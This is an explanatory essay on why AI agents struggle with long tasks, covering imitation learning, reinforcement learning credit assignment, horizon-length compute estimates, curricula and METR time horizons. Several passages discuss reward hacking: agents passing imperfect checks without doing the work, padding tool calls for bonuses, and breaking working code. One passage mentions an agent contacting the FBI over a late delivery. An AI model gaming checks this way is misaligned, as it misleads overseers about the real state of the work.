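One task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be acceptable without being one METR would want to run.

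Designing an evaluation is roughly what a manager asks of a junior researcher, and it is difficult in ways that matter in long projects. A good evaluation has to measure something important and be hard to pass by a trick. The designer may not find out whether it meets either requirement until people have spent weeks building and running it.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably the same as, or closely related to, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September. That test is based on a dataset of arguments that already had ratings. Such arguments have no answer key, so the natural standard is other people's ratings. A low score could therefore mean that a model reasons badly, or that its standards differ from those of the people who supplied the ratings.

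The September evaluation also included a race to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. An agent in that race can time each idea it tries and keep whatever works, but it has no similar way to check whether an argument is convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

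However, work that is hard to check automatically isn't always hard for agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the estimated success rates of agents at OpenAI between August and October 2026 as 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure is mostly code, which a program can at least partly test, whereas a good memo has no simple test. The comparison is rough because the tasks may have differed in length, but it suggests that the weakness doesn't extend to all work without a right answer. TechRadar reports that agents still have trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct.

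METR's evidence on judgment is still limited. The ratings depend on a small group of experts, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A year's improvement from one verbal grade to the next can't support a forecast the way a long series of measured time horizons might.

### Separate skills or ordinary difficulty

Perhaps long tasks don't require any special skills and just contain more hard decisions. Researchers can test this by taking a decision out of a long task and giving it to the agent as a separate task. If the agent still gets it wrong, the decision was too hard for it at any length. If the agent gets it right separately but wrong in the middle of a project, something about the long task caused the error.

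Models fall short at scoring philosophical arguments, even though a person can read and rate a page in a few minutes, so length can't be the reason. Designing an evaluation takes longer, but much of the difficulty is in having a good idea. Long research projects contain many decisions of this kind, which would make them hard even for an agent with perfect memory and no tendency to drift. This fits Hilton's model, in which the agent's success depends on the hardest part of the task.

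The Vending-Bench breakdowns look different, because the agents seem to have had the ability they needed and failed to use it during a long run. Most models would surely know, if asked, that a late delivery is no reason to contact the FBI. The same seems true of the investment agents, which knew how to pick low-emission companies but behaved differently depending on what was already in their context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* similarly observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. However, an accumulation of small errors would give the same impression, so that observation is weak evidence by itself. The models that broke down most dramatically are also old, and newer ones do better in both simulations.

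After 150 files, the billing agent has to choose between repairing the slow design and starting again. That choice is harder to classify. To turn it into a short question, someone must first work out which facts about those files matter, and doing so may be most of the skill. Newman included this ability to pick out the relevant details in his list of those that large projects stress. It is the best candidate for a skill that short tasks can't test, but none of these studies isolates it.

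An experiment could test whether an agent chooses its next step badly because its history misleads it or because the model lacks an ability that the decision requires. Researchers could stop the agent just before it decides and give the same files and records to a fresh copy of the model and to an engineer who had never seen the project. If the fresh copy chose better than the original agent, the history was misleading the agent. If the agent and the fresh copy both chose badly and the engineer chose well, the model would lack the required ability, and restarting it more often would not help.

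## What learning from recorded examples leaves out

Language models learn mostly from records of what people did, and those records leave out much of what happens during long projects. An agent may be bad at choosing between repairing a slow design and starting again, for example, because its training data rarely shows people making that choice.

In pretraining, a model that gives probability q to the token the author wrote next receives a penalty of ln(1/q), which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Developers often then fine-tune the model on demonstrations. For an agent, these are trajectories recorded from a person or a stronger model, and the penalty applies to the demonstrator's actions. Both stages are imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses only the recordings. *Computational-Statistical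 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

A model trained on recorded examples learns to choose the 41st action after the demonstrator's first 40, but in use it has to choose that action after 40 of its own. Suppose every engineer in the recordings chose one format for storing amounts of money before starting. An agent that mixes two formats in its first dozen billing files then has to continue a program unlike any in the recordings. Researchers who study text generation call this mismatch exposure bias, and those who study imitation learning call it covariate shift. It differs from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to copy its own errors, because an agent without that tendency could still choose badly in an unfamiliar situation.

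### Errors that grow with the square of length

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of errors caused by this mismatch can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner errs with probability e in situations the demonstrator would reach. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first error happens at any given step is at most e, so the chance that it happens at all is at most eT. It leads to at most T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most eT². If the learner instead recovers at once and stays as accurate as before, each error affects only one step, and the expected number is eT.

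With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that gives an upper limit of 10 wrong steps if the learner doesn't recover from errors, and an average of 0.1 if it does. The exact average without recovery is about 4.9, because an error partway through spoils only the steps that remain. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the average number of wrong steps if the learner recovers and nearly quadruples it if it doesn't.

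The chance of a perfect run is about 90% in both cases, since 0.999^100 doesn't depend on what happens after an error. If any error ruins the task, the chance of success is still p^n, and the squared term doesn't change it. The squared term matters when the amount of bad work matters, as it usually does, because the company would much rather repair one billing file than fifty.

### Corrections in the right places

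Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developers first train the learner on the demonstrator's own runs. They then let the learner act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each one. They add the answers to the earlier data, train again on all of it, and repeat. In a racing game, one of the paper's tests, a good driver's recordings rarely show a car about to leave the track. This happens often in the learner's own runs, and DAgger adds the right steering for those situations to the training data.

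Ross and colleagues proved that with DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTe. T is the number of steps in the task, e is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one error can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. DAgger doesn't help when an error can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the customer records, because u is then large.

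The method needs a demonstrator who is available when needed. For the billing migration, an engineer would have to study hundreds of strange, half-translated programs and choose the next action for each.

### The reply from Foster, Block and Misra

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the squared growth isn't inherent in imitation, though many researchers had taken it to mean that learning from recordings alone is a poor way to learn long tasks. Probabilities multiply across steps, so the penalties ln(1/q) for each step add up to the penalty for the whole trajectory. Training on this penalty, known as log loss, therefore fits the model to whole trajectories as well as to single steps.

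They then bound the chance that the learner and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. Both have been in the same situations up to the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. With n demonstrations, it is at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on how many different behaviours the model could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear in this bound. If the chance of any disagreement is 1%, the learner's success rate on a pass-or-fail task is at most one percentage point below the demonstrator's. On a 100-step task that awards one point per step, the learner loses at most one point on average, even if it never recovers from a disagreement.

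This result is consistent with the earlier one because the two hold different things fixed as the task grows. Ross and Bagnell fixed the error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of complete demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more to learn from.

Their result needs several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, or at least not need a more complex set of behaviours as the task gets longer.
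- The total score must have a fixed ceiling. If every step earns its own points, the loss grows in proportion to length.
- The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns points, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of length.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps and found that longer tasks did not noticeably increase the learner's loss. But a small language model that had to close nested brackets in the right order got worse as length increased. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex model, which would break the second condition. The bracket test is the closest of their four tests to what language models do.

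Language-model agents meet some of the conditions. A model uses the same weights for every token, and many agent tasks are pass or fail. It is doubtful that they meet the first condition. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a model of limited size may be unable to represent something as varied as all the text on the internet, and that a small model may be unable to represent a larger one it is trained to copy. They prove that in such cases the error from next-token prediction can grow in proportion to length, even when training could have produced a much better imitator. No training method that adds up a separate penalty for each token can avoid this in general. Other methods can in principle, but the one they analyse needs too much computation to be practical.

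A demonstrator may also act on information that the recording doesn't contain. If an engineer changed a tax rule after a phone call with the accountants, a model that sees only the files can't learn when to do the same. And the guarantee assumes many complete demonstrations of the same kind of task, but nobody has recorded hundreds of migrations of this billing program.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) suggests that the mismatch does limited harm. It found that generating from a model's own text somewhat reduced quality, but that the loss did not grow as the text got longer, because models tended to recover. The models are old, though, and it is easier to recover from a bad sentence in a story than from a wrong data format in a program, because a story can continue acceptably in many ways.

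### Corrections for language-model agents

In the billing example, asking an engineer for thousands of corrections would be far too expensive. But when the learner is a small language model, a larger model can supply the corrections. Two recent studies did this with software agents and tested the resulting agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each report, the agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests.

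Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether learners drift away from their demonstrators. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models trained on recordings of it on the same ten problems, 50 times each. They then converted every history into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how far the learners' histories were from Claude's. The gap shrank slightly over the first ten turns, grew sharply until about turn 30, and kept growing after that. This shows that the learners ended up in different situations from Claude, but not that those situations were worse, since two good engineers could also diverge.

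Lauffer and colleagues then let a learner with 32 billion parameters start each task and had Claude take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. They didn't tell Claude that another model had done the earlier work. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before Claude found and fixed it. They kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the learner only on Claude's part.

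| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None beyond its initial training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full Claude runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full runs | 40.0% |

The mixture of 1,922 runs beat a larger set of full demonstrations, so the quantity of data can't explain the gain, which was only three percentage points, or 15 bugs.

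Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, they chose at random whether the learner or a stronger teacher would act, and they reduced the teacher's share as training went on. The learner trained on the action the teacher would have taken at every turn, including turns when the learner acted. A model with 4 billion parameters fixed 27.3% of bugs after this training, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's successful runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. A version in which the teacher took over once and finished the task, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, produced results between these two figures for each model.

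Mixing turns seems to matter because a weak learner acting alone soon ends up in a hopeless situation, where advice on what to do is little use. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 20 of 100 bugs when trained with mixed turns, compared with 13 when it had acted alone and the teacher had only graded its choices.

Both studies suggest that small models copying larger ones don't meet Foster and colleagues' conditions, because corrections should have added little if they did. The studies are weaker evidence about long tasks. If errors compound as Ross and Bagnell describe, corrections should help more as tasks get longer, but an overall score doesn't show whether they did. Lauffer and colleagues came closest to testing this. They got slightly better results from corrections that began after turn 15 (32.6%) than from those that began in the first six turns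 (31.0%), a difference of eight bugs. Chen and colleagues warn that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes reflects weak tests or leaked answers. This affects the absolute scores more than a comparison between two ways of training the same model.

### Finished products and missing processes

Developers could learn a lot from complete recordings of month-long projects, even without a demonstrator available, but few such recordings exist. A public code repository may contain a finished billing program, but it rarely includes the design the programmers spent an afternoon on and then abandoned, or the checks they ran before they trusted a result. Training on finished work therefore mostly covers situations that follow good decisions, so the model learns little about what to do after a bad one.

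This argument is plausible but easy to overstate. Version histories keep some abandoned changes, code reviews keep objections, and people on internet forums often explain what they tried and why it failed. Most of these records cover hours or days of work, which may be enough if Ngo is right that long projects break down into parts that people can do separately. But if Newman is right that large projects need skills of their own, the records leave out the most important part, because no single review or thread shows someone keeping a whole project on course.

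Li and colleagues' results offer some support for the view that models lack examples of process. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model submitted a fix for only 52.1% of bugs, mostly because it ran out of steps or context. After training on the teacher's recordings, it submitted one for 97.6%. The share of submitted fixes that worked rose only from 21.5% to 23.5%, so the recordings seem mainly to have taught the model to finish its attempts. When the training also included corrections, that share rose to 27.9%. These shares may understate what the model learned, because the extra submissions were probably for harder bugs.

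However, recording everything would not be enough. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger model on the learner's part of each run as well as Claude's, it fixed 31.8% of bugs, almost the same as with no further training. A smaller model did equally well either way. Even successful runs can teach bad habits. In fewer than 4% of the runs, the agent passed the tests despite having repeated an action or read file after file without doing anything else. Leaving those runs in the training data lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A full recording of a month's work would contain many false starts, and someone would have to decide which parts a model should copy.

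### Training on agents' own records

People almost never leave complete records of their work, but agents do, so developers increasingly train models on trajectories that other models produced. A very long trajectory may not fit in the context window of the model being trained. *KLong* (2026) cuts such trajectories into overlapping pieces. Its tasks start with reading a research paper, so every piece begins with the instructions and that reading, followed by as much of the later history as fits. This resembles what an agent sees when its harness discards old text. But if the original model based a decision on something that the cut removed, the model being trained has to imitate that decision without seeing the reason for it.

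*TrajLong* (2026) instead turns trajectories into exercises. The model has to find the evidence for a claim in a long record, combine facts from different parts of it, or work out the state of something at a given time. The paper reports that two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, did better on both long-context and agent tests after this training than after training on the trajectories themselves. If this result holds up, a model can learn from long records how to keep track of a task, which it may not learn by copying one action after another.

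Synthetic trajectories have their own limit, because a teacher can only demonstrate what it can already do. On 2,308 problems that a model was already known to be able to solve, 62.3% of Lauffer and colleagues' runs passed the tests and could serve as training data. On 2,476 additional problems, which proved harder, only 12% of runs passed.

For month-long work, the yield could be far lower. A teacher with a 50% time horizon of one working day and a constant hazard rate would complete a project of 20 working days about once in a million attempts. With the falling hazard that Hamilton found for AI models, it would succeed about 1.5% of the time, although this extrapolates his curve well beyond the data. Most of the successes would also come from the easiest projects, which contain the fewest mistakes to learn from.

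## Why reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher who can already do the task, because the model learns from scores on its own attempts. It therefore practises in the situations its own actions lead to, which avoids the mismatch that can make an imitator's errors grow with the square of a task's length. But it learns only from differences in score between attempts, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails, as happens on a long enough task.

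### One round of training

Suppose developers want an agent to get better at translating billing files. In one round of training, the agent makes eight attempts at the same file, and a program tests each result. A passing attempt earns a reward of 1, and a failing one earns 0. This is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final result. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the model's weights to make every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely.

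GRPO, a popular training method, does essentially this. It relies on an expression that researchers call the policy gradient. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, use a version equivalent to this:

change in weights ∝ average of (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ)]

The average runs over all the attempts. R is the reward for one attempt, and b is the average reward. π(a₁) is the probability the model gave its first action, and ∇ log π(a₁) is the change to the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Every action in an attempt gets the same multiplier, R − b, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. If all eight attempts fail, R and b are both zero, so the model learns nothing from the round.

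### What length costs

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its errors completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts. If its attempts are divided into groups of eight, about 97% of the groups will contain at least one success. The same agent completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, so only one group in roughly 3,600 contains a success it can learn from. In a simplified model of such tasks, Motwani and colleagues show that an update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. That chance falls exponentially with task length, so developers need exponentially more attempts for an equally useful update.

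Each attempt at a longer task also takes more computation. The agent in this example takes about 56 steps per success on the short task and 5.7 million on the long one. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that the memory and computing power needed for training rise steeply with the length of a model's response. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, points out that an agent that runs out of context before it answers gets no feedback on its result. Training time is also a limit. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of a ten-hour video game, which an agent would need ten billion hours to play a billion times.

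Even when an attempt succeeds, it is hard to tell which actions helped. If the agent finishes the billing program despite choosing a poor date format in the third file, training makes that choice more likely. Similarly, if one bad line ruins an otherwise excellent attempt, training makes hundreds of good actions less likely. These mistakes average out over many attempts, but they add noise to every update. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns against assuming that this noise grows with length by a fixed rule, because it also depends on the baseline b and on how the agent's actions vary together. The survey cites RAGEN, a study in which agents with little feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

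*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) presents evidence that outcome rewards fail on longer tasks. After GRPO training, a small Qwen model completed 76.7% of simulated household tasks that needed at most four steps, but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. A constant error rate would produce a similar drop, since the model would complete a task twice as long 0.767², or 59%, of the time. The paper's better evidence is that in 39 to 47% of training attempts, the agent reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and received the same reward as if it had achieved nothing.

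Long tasks are also harder to check. A program can compare the invoices from the old and new billing systems, but it can't tell whether engineers will find the new code easy to maintain, and nobody may know for a year. METR's researchers had to score AI-designed evaluations themselves for a similar reason. Developers can use another model or an approximate test as the judge, but the judge's mistakes matter more when success is rare. Suppose that 1% of failed attempts pass the check by mistake. On the 20-step task, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are really failures. On the 200-step task, 28,500 attempts include about one success and 285 failures that pass the check, so more than 99% of the rewards go to failures. Training would then teach the agent to pass the check without doing the work, perhaps by writing code that handles only the test invoices.

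### Effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known early attempt to quantify how longer tasks increase the computation needed for training. It estimates how much computation developers would need to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. A central quantity in the estimate is the effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it's clear whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measures this in seconds of the model's experience. When a model predicts text, each word provides immediate feedback, so the effective horizon is about a second. For a model learning to run companies, it could be years. Rare or noisy feedback also lengthens the effective horizon, so it depends on more than the length of the task.

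Cotra's formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

The compute needed to train a model is F × H × K × P^α, where F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of experience that a model of that size needs. If the other terms stay the same, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training compute.

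Cotra gives the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With 3 billion parameters, it would need about 65 billion horizons of experience. At the prices Cotra assumed, training would cost about $200 million if each horizon lasts an hour and about $65,000 if each lasts a second.

Cotra considered horizons from one second to many years plausible for a transformative system, and called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

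| Hypothesis | Median effective horizon | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 |

The argument for a long horizon is that such a system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. People evolved that ability through selection over whole generations, so training might need feedback over similar periods. Cotra also lists ways around this, such as having people judge each action as it happens, or training a model on short steps of reasoning and then combining the steps.

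Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how the cost grows in a deliberately artificial setting. Their model saw one handwritten digit at a time and earned a reward at once for naming it correctly. They then made credit assignment harder by having the training program credit each answer with rewards from roughly the next h digits, although an answer affected only its own reward. They calculated that the noise in the gradient should be

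fixed part + (h + 1/h − 2) × second part.

The fixed part comes from the task itself, and the second part comes from wrongly assigned credit and vanishes when h is 1. For large h, the expression is almost linear in h. As predicted, the number of digits the model needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly as h rose to 256, though the fit was worse at short horizons.

So Cotra's multiplication holds only once the part of the cost that grows with h is much larger than the fixed part. If the fixed part is 100 times larger at h = 1, raising h to 100 only about doubles the total cost. Raising h from 10,000 to 20,000 also nearly doubles it. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever reach the range where cost is proportional to horizon. Their experiment also leaves out the problem of rare success, because the model earned a reward for every correct digit.

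More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more training a language model needs as proofs get deeper. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, they gave a model facts and rules, such as "Alice is a cat" and "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and asked which of several conclusions followed. They varied the depth of the proof, D, and counted the training steps the model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps grew in proportion to D^1.05 when all the rules were simple if-then statements, and to D^2.60 when rules could also contain "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore required about twice as much training in the simplest logic and about six times as much in the richest.

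Neither figure is exponential, and the paper concludes that trouble with long reasoning isn't built into the architecture of language models. But this looks easier than agent work because the questions are multiple choice. A model that guesses is sometimes right however deep the proof is, so it always gets some reward, while an agent can't produce a working billing program by guessing.

The rest of Cotra's forecast has been only partly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Faster growth affects when developers could afford a given training run, but not how a longer horizon changes its cost.

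Wrongly assigned credit can therefore increase the amount of training needed roughly in proportion to task length, while waiting for a first success can increase it exponentially. Most remedies address the exponential increase first.

### Starting with short tasks

A curriculum trains a model on easy tasks before hard ones. Motwani and colleagues built one from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by linking problems into chains, with each answer used in the next question. For example, a babysitter's pay might determine the price of a wallet, which determines how much money somebody still needs. A program checks only the last answer, and developers can make chains of any length without writing new problems. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

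The table shows the share of chains that the model solved, together with three alternatives that used the same amount of training computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
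| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum improved results at every length. The model also got better at tests it had not trained on. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Its score on a logic test rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although its geometry score fell slightly.

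Motwani and colleagues explain the advantage with their simplified model. If the agent masters each length before moving on, it nearly always gets through the earlier steps, so almost every attempt tests the new one. The number of attempts needed per update then grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially. But the agent has to become very reliable before it moves to longer tasks. To finish 200 steps half the time, it needs 99.65% accuracy on each step. The proof also assumes that each step has its own parameters and that the model forgets nothing, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every step.

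They also argue that long chains need skills that single problems don't teach. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of pairs, but this one solved only 35.1%. But their figures don't show that the difficulty grows with length. Each extra problem cut the untrained model's success to between 33% and 57% of its previous level, with no steady trend. The model seems bad at using one answer in the next question, whether the chain has two problems or five. The curriculum raised the average success per added problem from 46% to 58%, so the model probably did lack a skill, but it already needed that skill for chains of two.

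Developers can also adjust task length during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) changes the number of turns an agent may take as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues found that a curriculum made training on their logic problems substantially more efficient.

### Finding the actions that mattered

Rewards for intermediate steps give the agent something to learn from when the whole attempt fails. In the billing migration, it might earn a reward when all the tests for customer accounts pass. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning* divides each attempt at such milestones, adjusts each action's reward according to when it happened within its piece, and compares attempts both piece by piece and as a whole. An action that helped complete the customer accounts can then get credit even if the agent later ruins the invoices. The paper reports relative gains over GRPO of 26.2% to 73.6%, with larger gains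 on longer tasks. The share of attempts that contributed to training rose from 23.7% to 82.0%.

An agent may learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the job. For example, if developers reward an agent for each tool call, it can make useless calls. *LexiHorizon* therefore limits its bonus for tool calls and gives it only when the final answer also earns some reward, so the bonus no longer helps when every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues also warn that if researchers judge progress by the same intermediate signs in training and in testing, a mistake about what counts as progress will affect both, and the test won't reveal it.

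Turn-level credit assignment gives each turn its own score. These scores can come from a critic, a model that estimates the chance of success from the current situation. If the estimate falls from 60% to 20% after the agent deletes a table, that action scores −0.4, whatever happens afterwards. GRPO has no critic and compares every action with the average result of attempts from the start of the task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that this comparison works for single-turn tasks but becomes inaccurate over many turns, and that methods without a critic struggle to reduce the noise and may add to it. But the critic learns from the same attempts as the agent, so if nearly all of them fail, it will predict failure everywhere and provide little help.

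Developers can avoid training a critic by saving the state of a task and making several new attempts from that point. In the 200-step example, an agent that starts from a correct state at step 180 succeeds 36% of the time. Developers can begin there and move the starting point earlier as the agent improves, which is a curriculum in reverse. They can also check whether an action helped by making new attempts from just before and just after it. With sixteen attempts, though, the estimate of a 36% chance is only accurate to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large mistake but not a small one. This method also needs a correct state to start from and an environment that developers can copy, which is possible with a folder of billing files but not with a customer's reaction to a wrong invoice.

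If an attempt is longer than the context window, training has to include whatever the harness does to shorten the history, as *CompactionRL* does with summaries. *KLong* mentions Context-Folding, in which agents manage their own working context, and MEM1, which trains agents to use a constant amount of memory throughout a task. *LexiHorizon* keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the most recent tool outputs in full. These methods make very long attempts possible but don't solve credit assignment. A summary that the agent writes after the 26th billing file may cause an error at the 200th, but the reward doesn't arrive until after the 300th.

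### Whether training on short tasks is enough

Even with these remedies, year-long tasks are expensive to practise, so it matters a lot whether developers need to train on them at all. Some researchers expect skills from short, checkable tasks to carry over. Cotra gives the example of a model that practises arithmetic on small numbers and may learn rules that work for any size, because that is the easiest way to get every answer right. The AI Futures Project points out that people treat a big project as a series of smaller goals. An agent that learned to plan, organise its work and pick up new skills might therefore not need separate practice at every length. Thinking models offer some support for this view, since reinforcement learning seems to have made the Qwen3 models less likely to repeat their own earlier mistakes.

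The opposing view is that agents get good at the task lengths they train on. *Reasoning Cache* explains why training at one length can hurt performance at another. If training rewards only attempts that finish within a limit, the model learns to stop near that limit, even on tasks that need more work. If it continues past the limit, it faces situations that did not occur in training.

Cotra shows how much the cost of training depends on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. Suppose a model needs practice at horizons that grow tenfold from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. A share q of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The better short skills carry over, the higher q is. If q is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 20%, it is 4.4 years, and by Cotra's formula the training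 would cost about 150,000 times as much.

In some recent experiments, researchers trained models on tasks of one length and tested them on tasks of another. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly, but then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and no 16-step ones. The model made no errors on the short tasks, so a small, constant error rate can't explain the drop. When the history contained only correct steps, its accuracy after the fourth step was still only 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks, so its own earlier mistakes can't be the only cause. At 68.8% accuracy, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time, which is close to the observed 25%. Models learned the longer workflows when trained on them directly.

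This is good evidence that a perfect score at one length doesn't guarantee competence at twice that length. But the model learned by imitating correct actions, so reinforcement learning might have produced a different result. The longer tasks also had both more steps and more accumulated material, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

The results on chains of school problems are more hopeful for reinforcement learning. Motwani and colleagues' model solved 6.3% of five-problem chains after training on chains of at most two, up from 3.6%, and 9.8% after training on chains of up to five. Training on single problems made almost no difference. The model trained on chains of up to five also solved 3.2% of seven-problem chains, compared with 0.8% before training.

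How well skills carry over to longer tasks may also depend on whether the tasks are broad or deep. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained models on logical statements with proofs up to a fixed length and tested them on longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well on broad, shallow problems but did worse than models without written reasoning on narrow, deep ones. Working on a billing program with 300 largely separate files resembles the broad problems, while tracing one wrong invoice back through a long series of earlier decisions is closer to the deep ones.

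Training at longer lengths can also cause problems. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at lengths from 4K to 16K, probably counted in tokens. The 4K agents gave up too early. The 16K agents were best at recovering from problems, but they also kept working on tasks they had already solved, and sometimes broke a working program while fixing a minor formatting issue. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many turns. Eight attempts are too few to trust that difference, but the records of individual runs also show 16K agents continuing to work after solving the task.

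Practice at single steps apparently doesn't teach a model to link them, but practice at short chains helps with somewhat longer ones. This favours including some training on long tasks, but doesn't show how much is needed. The experiments also can't show whether skills learned over hours carry over to months, because a chain of eight school problems or a workflow of 16 steps is far shorter than a month of work.

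AI companies rarely publish the mix of task lengths they train on. The AI Futures Project guesses that perhaps 90% of training is predicting the next token, 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. It also quotes METR's suggestion that time horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers used outcome rewards to train models to take many actions in sequence. METR added that this could be a one-time gain. Cursor's training of its Composer model across compactions shows that at least one company trains on tasks too long for a single context window. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks of several hours don't show whether it trained its agents on tasks that long.

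According to Cotra, a typical game of Dota 2, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but an older OpenAI bot learned to play it well with a training horizon of only about two minutes. Its fast combat was strong enough to make up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. A coding agent could similarly do well on tests by writing excellent individual files, but still be poor at deciding whether a slow design is worth repairing.

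## Measuring AI performance by how long tasks take people

To find out whether agents are getting better at long work, researchers need a way to compare the lengths of very different tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured each task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A chart of the results from METR, where they work, shows the best models' time horizons doubling every few months. Investors, politicians and forecasters now treat that chart as evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

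### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores every result.

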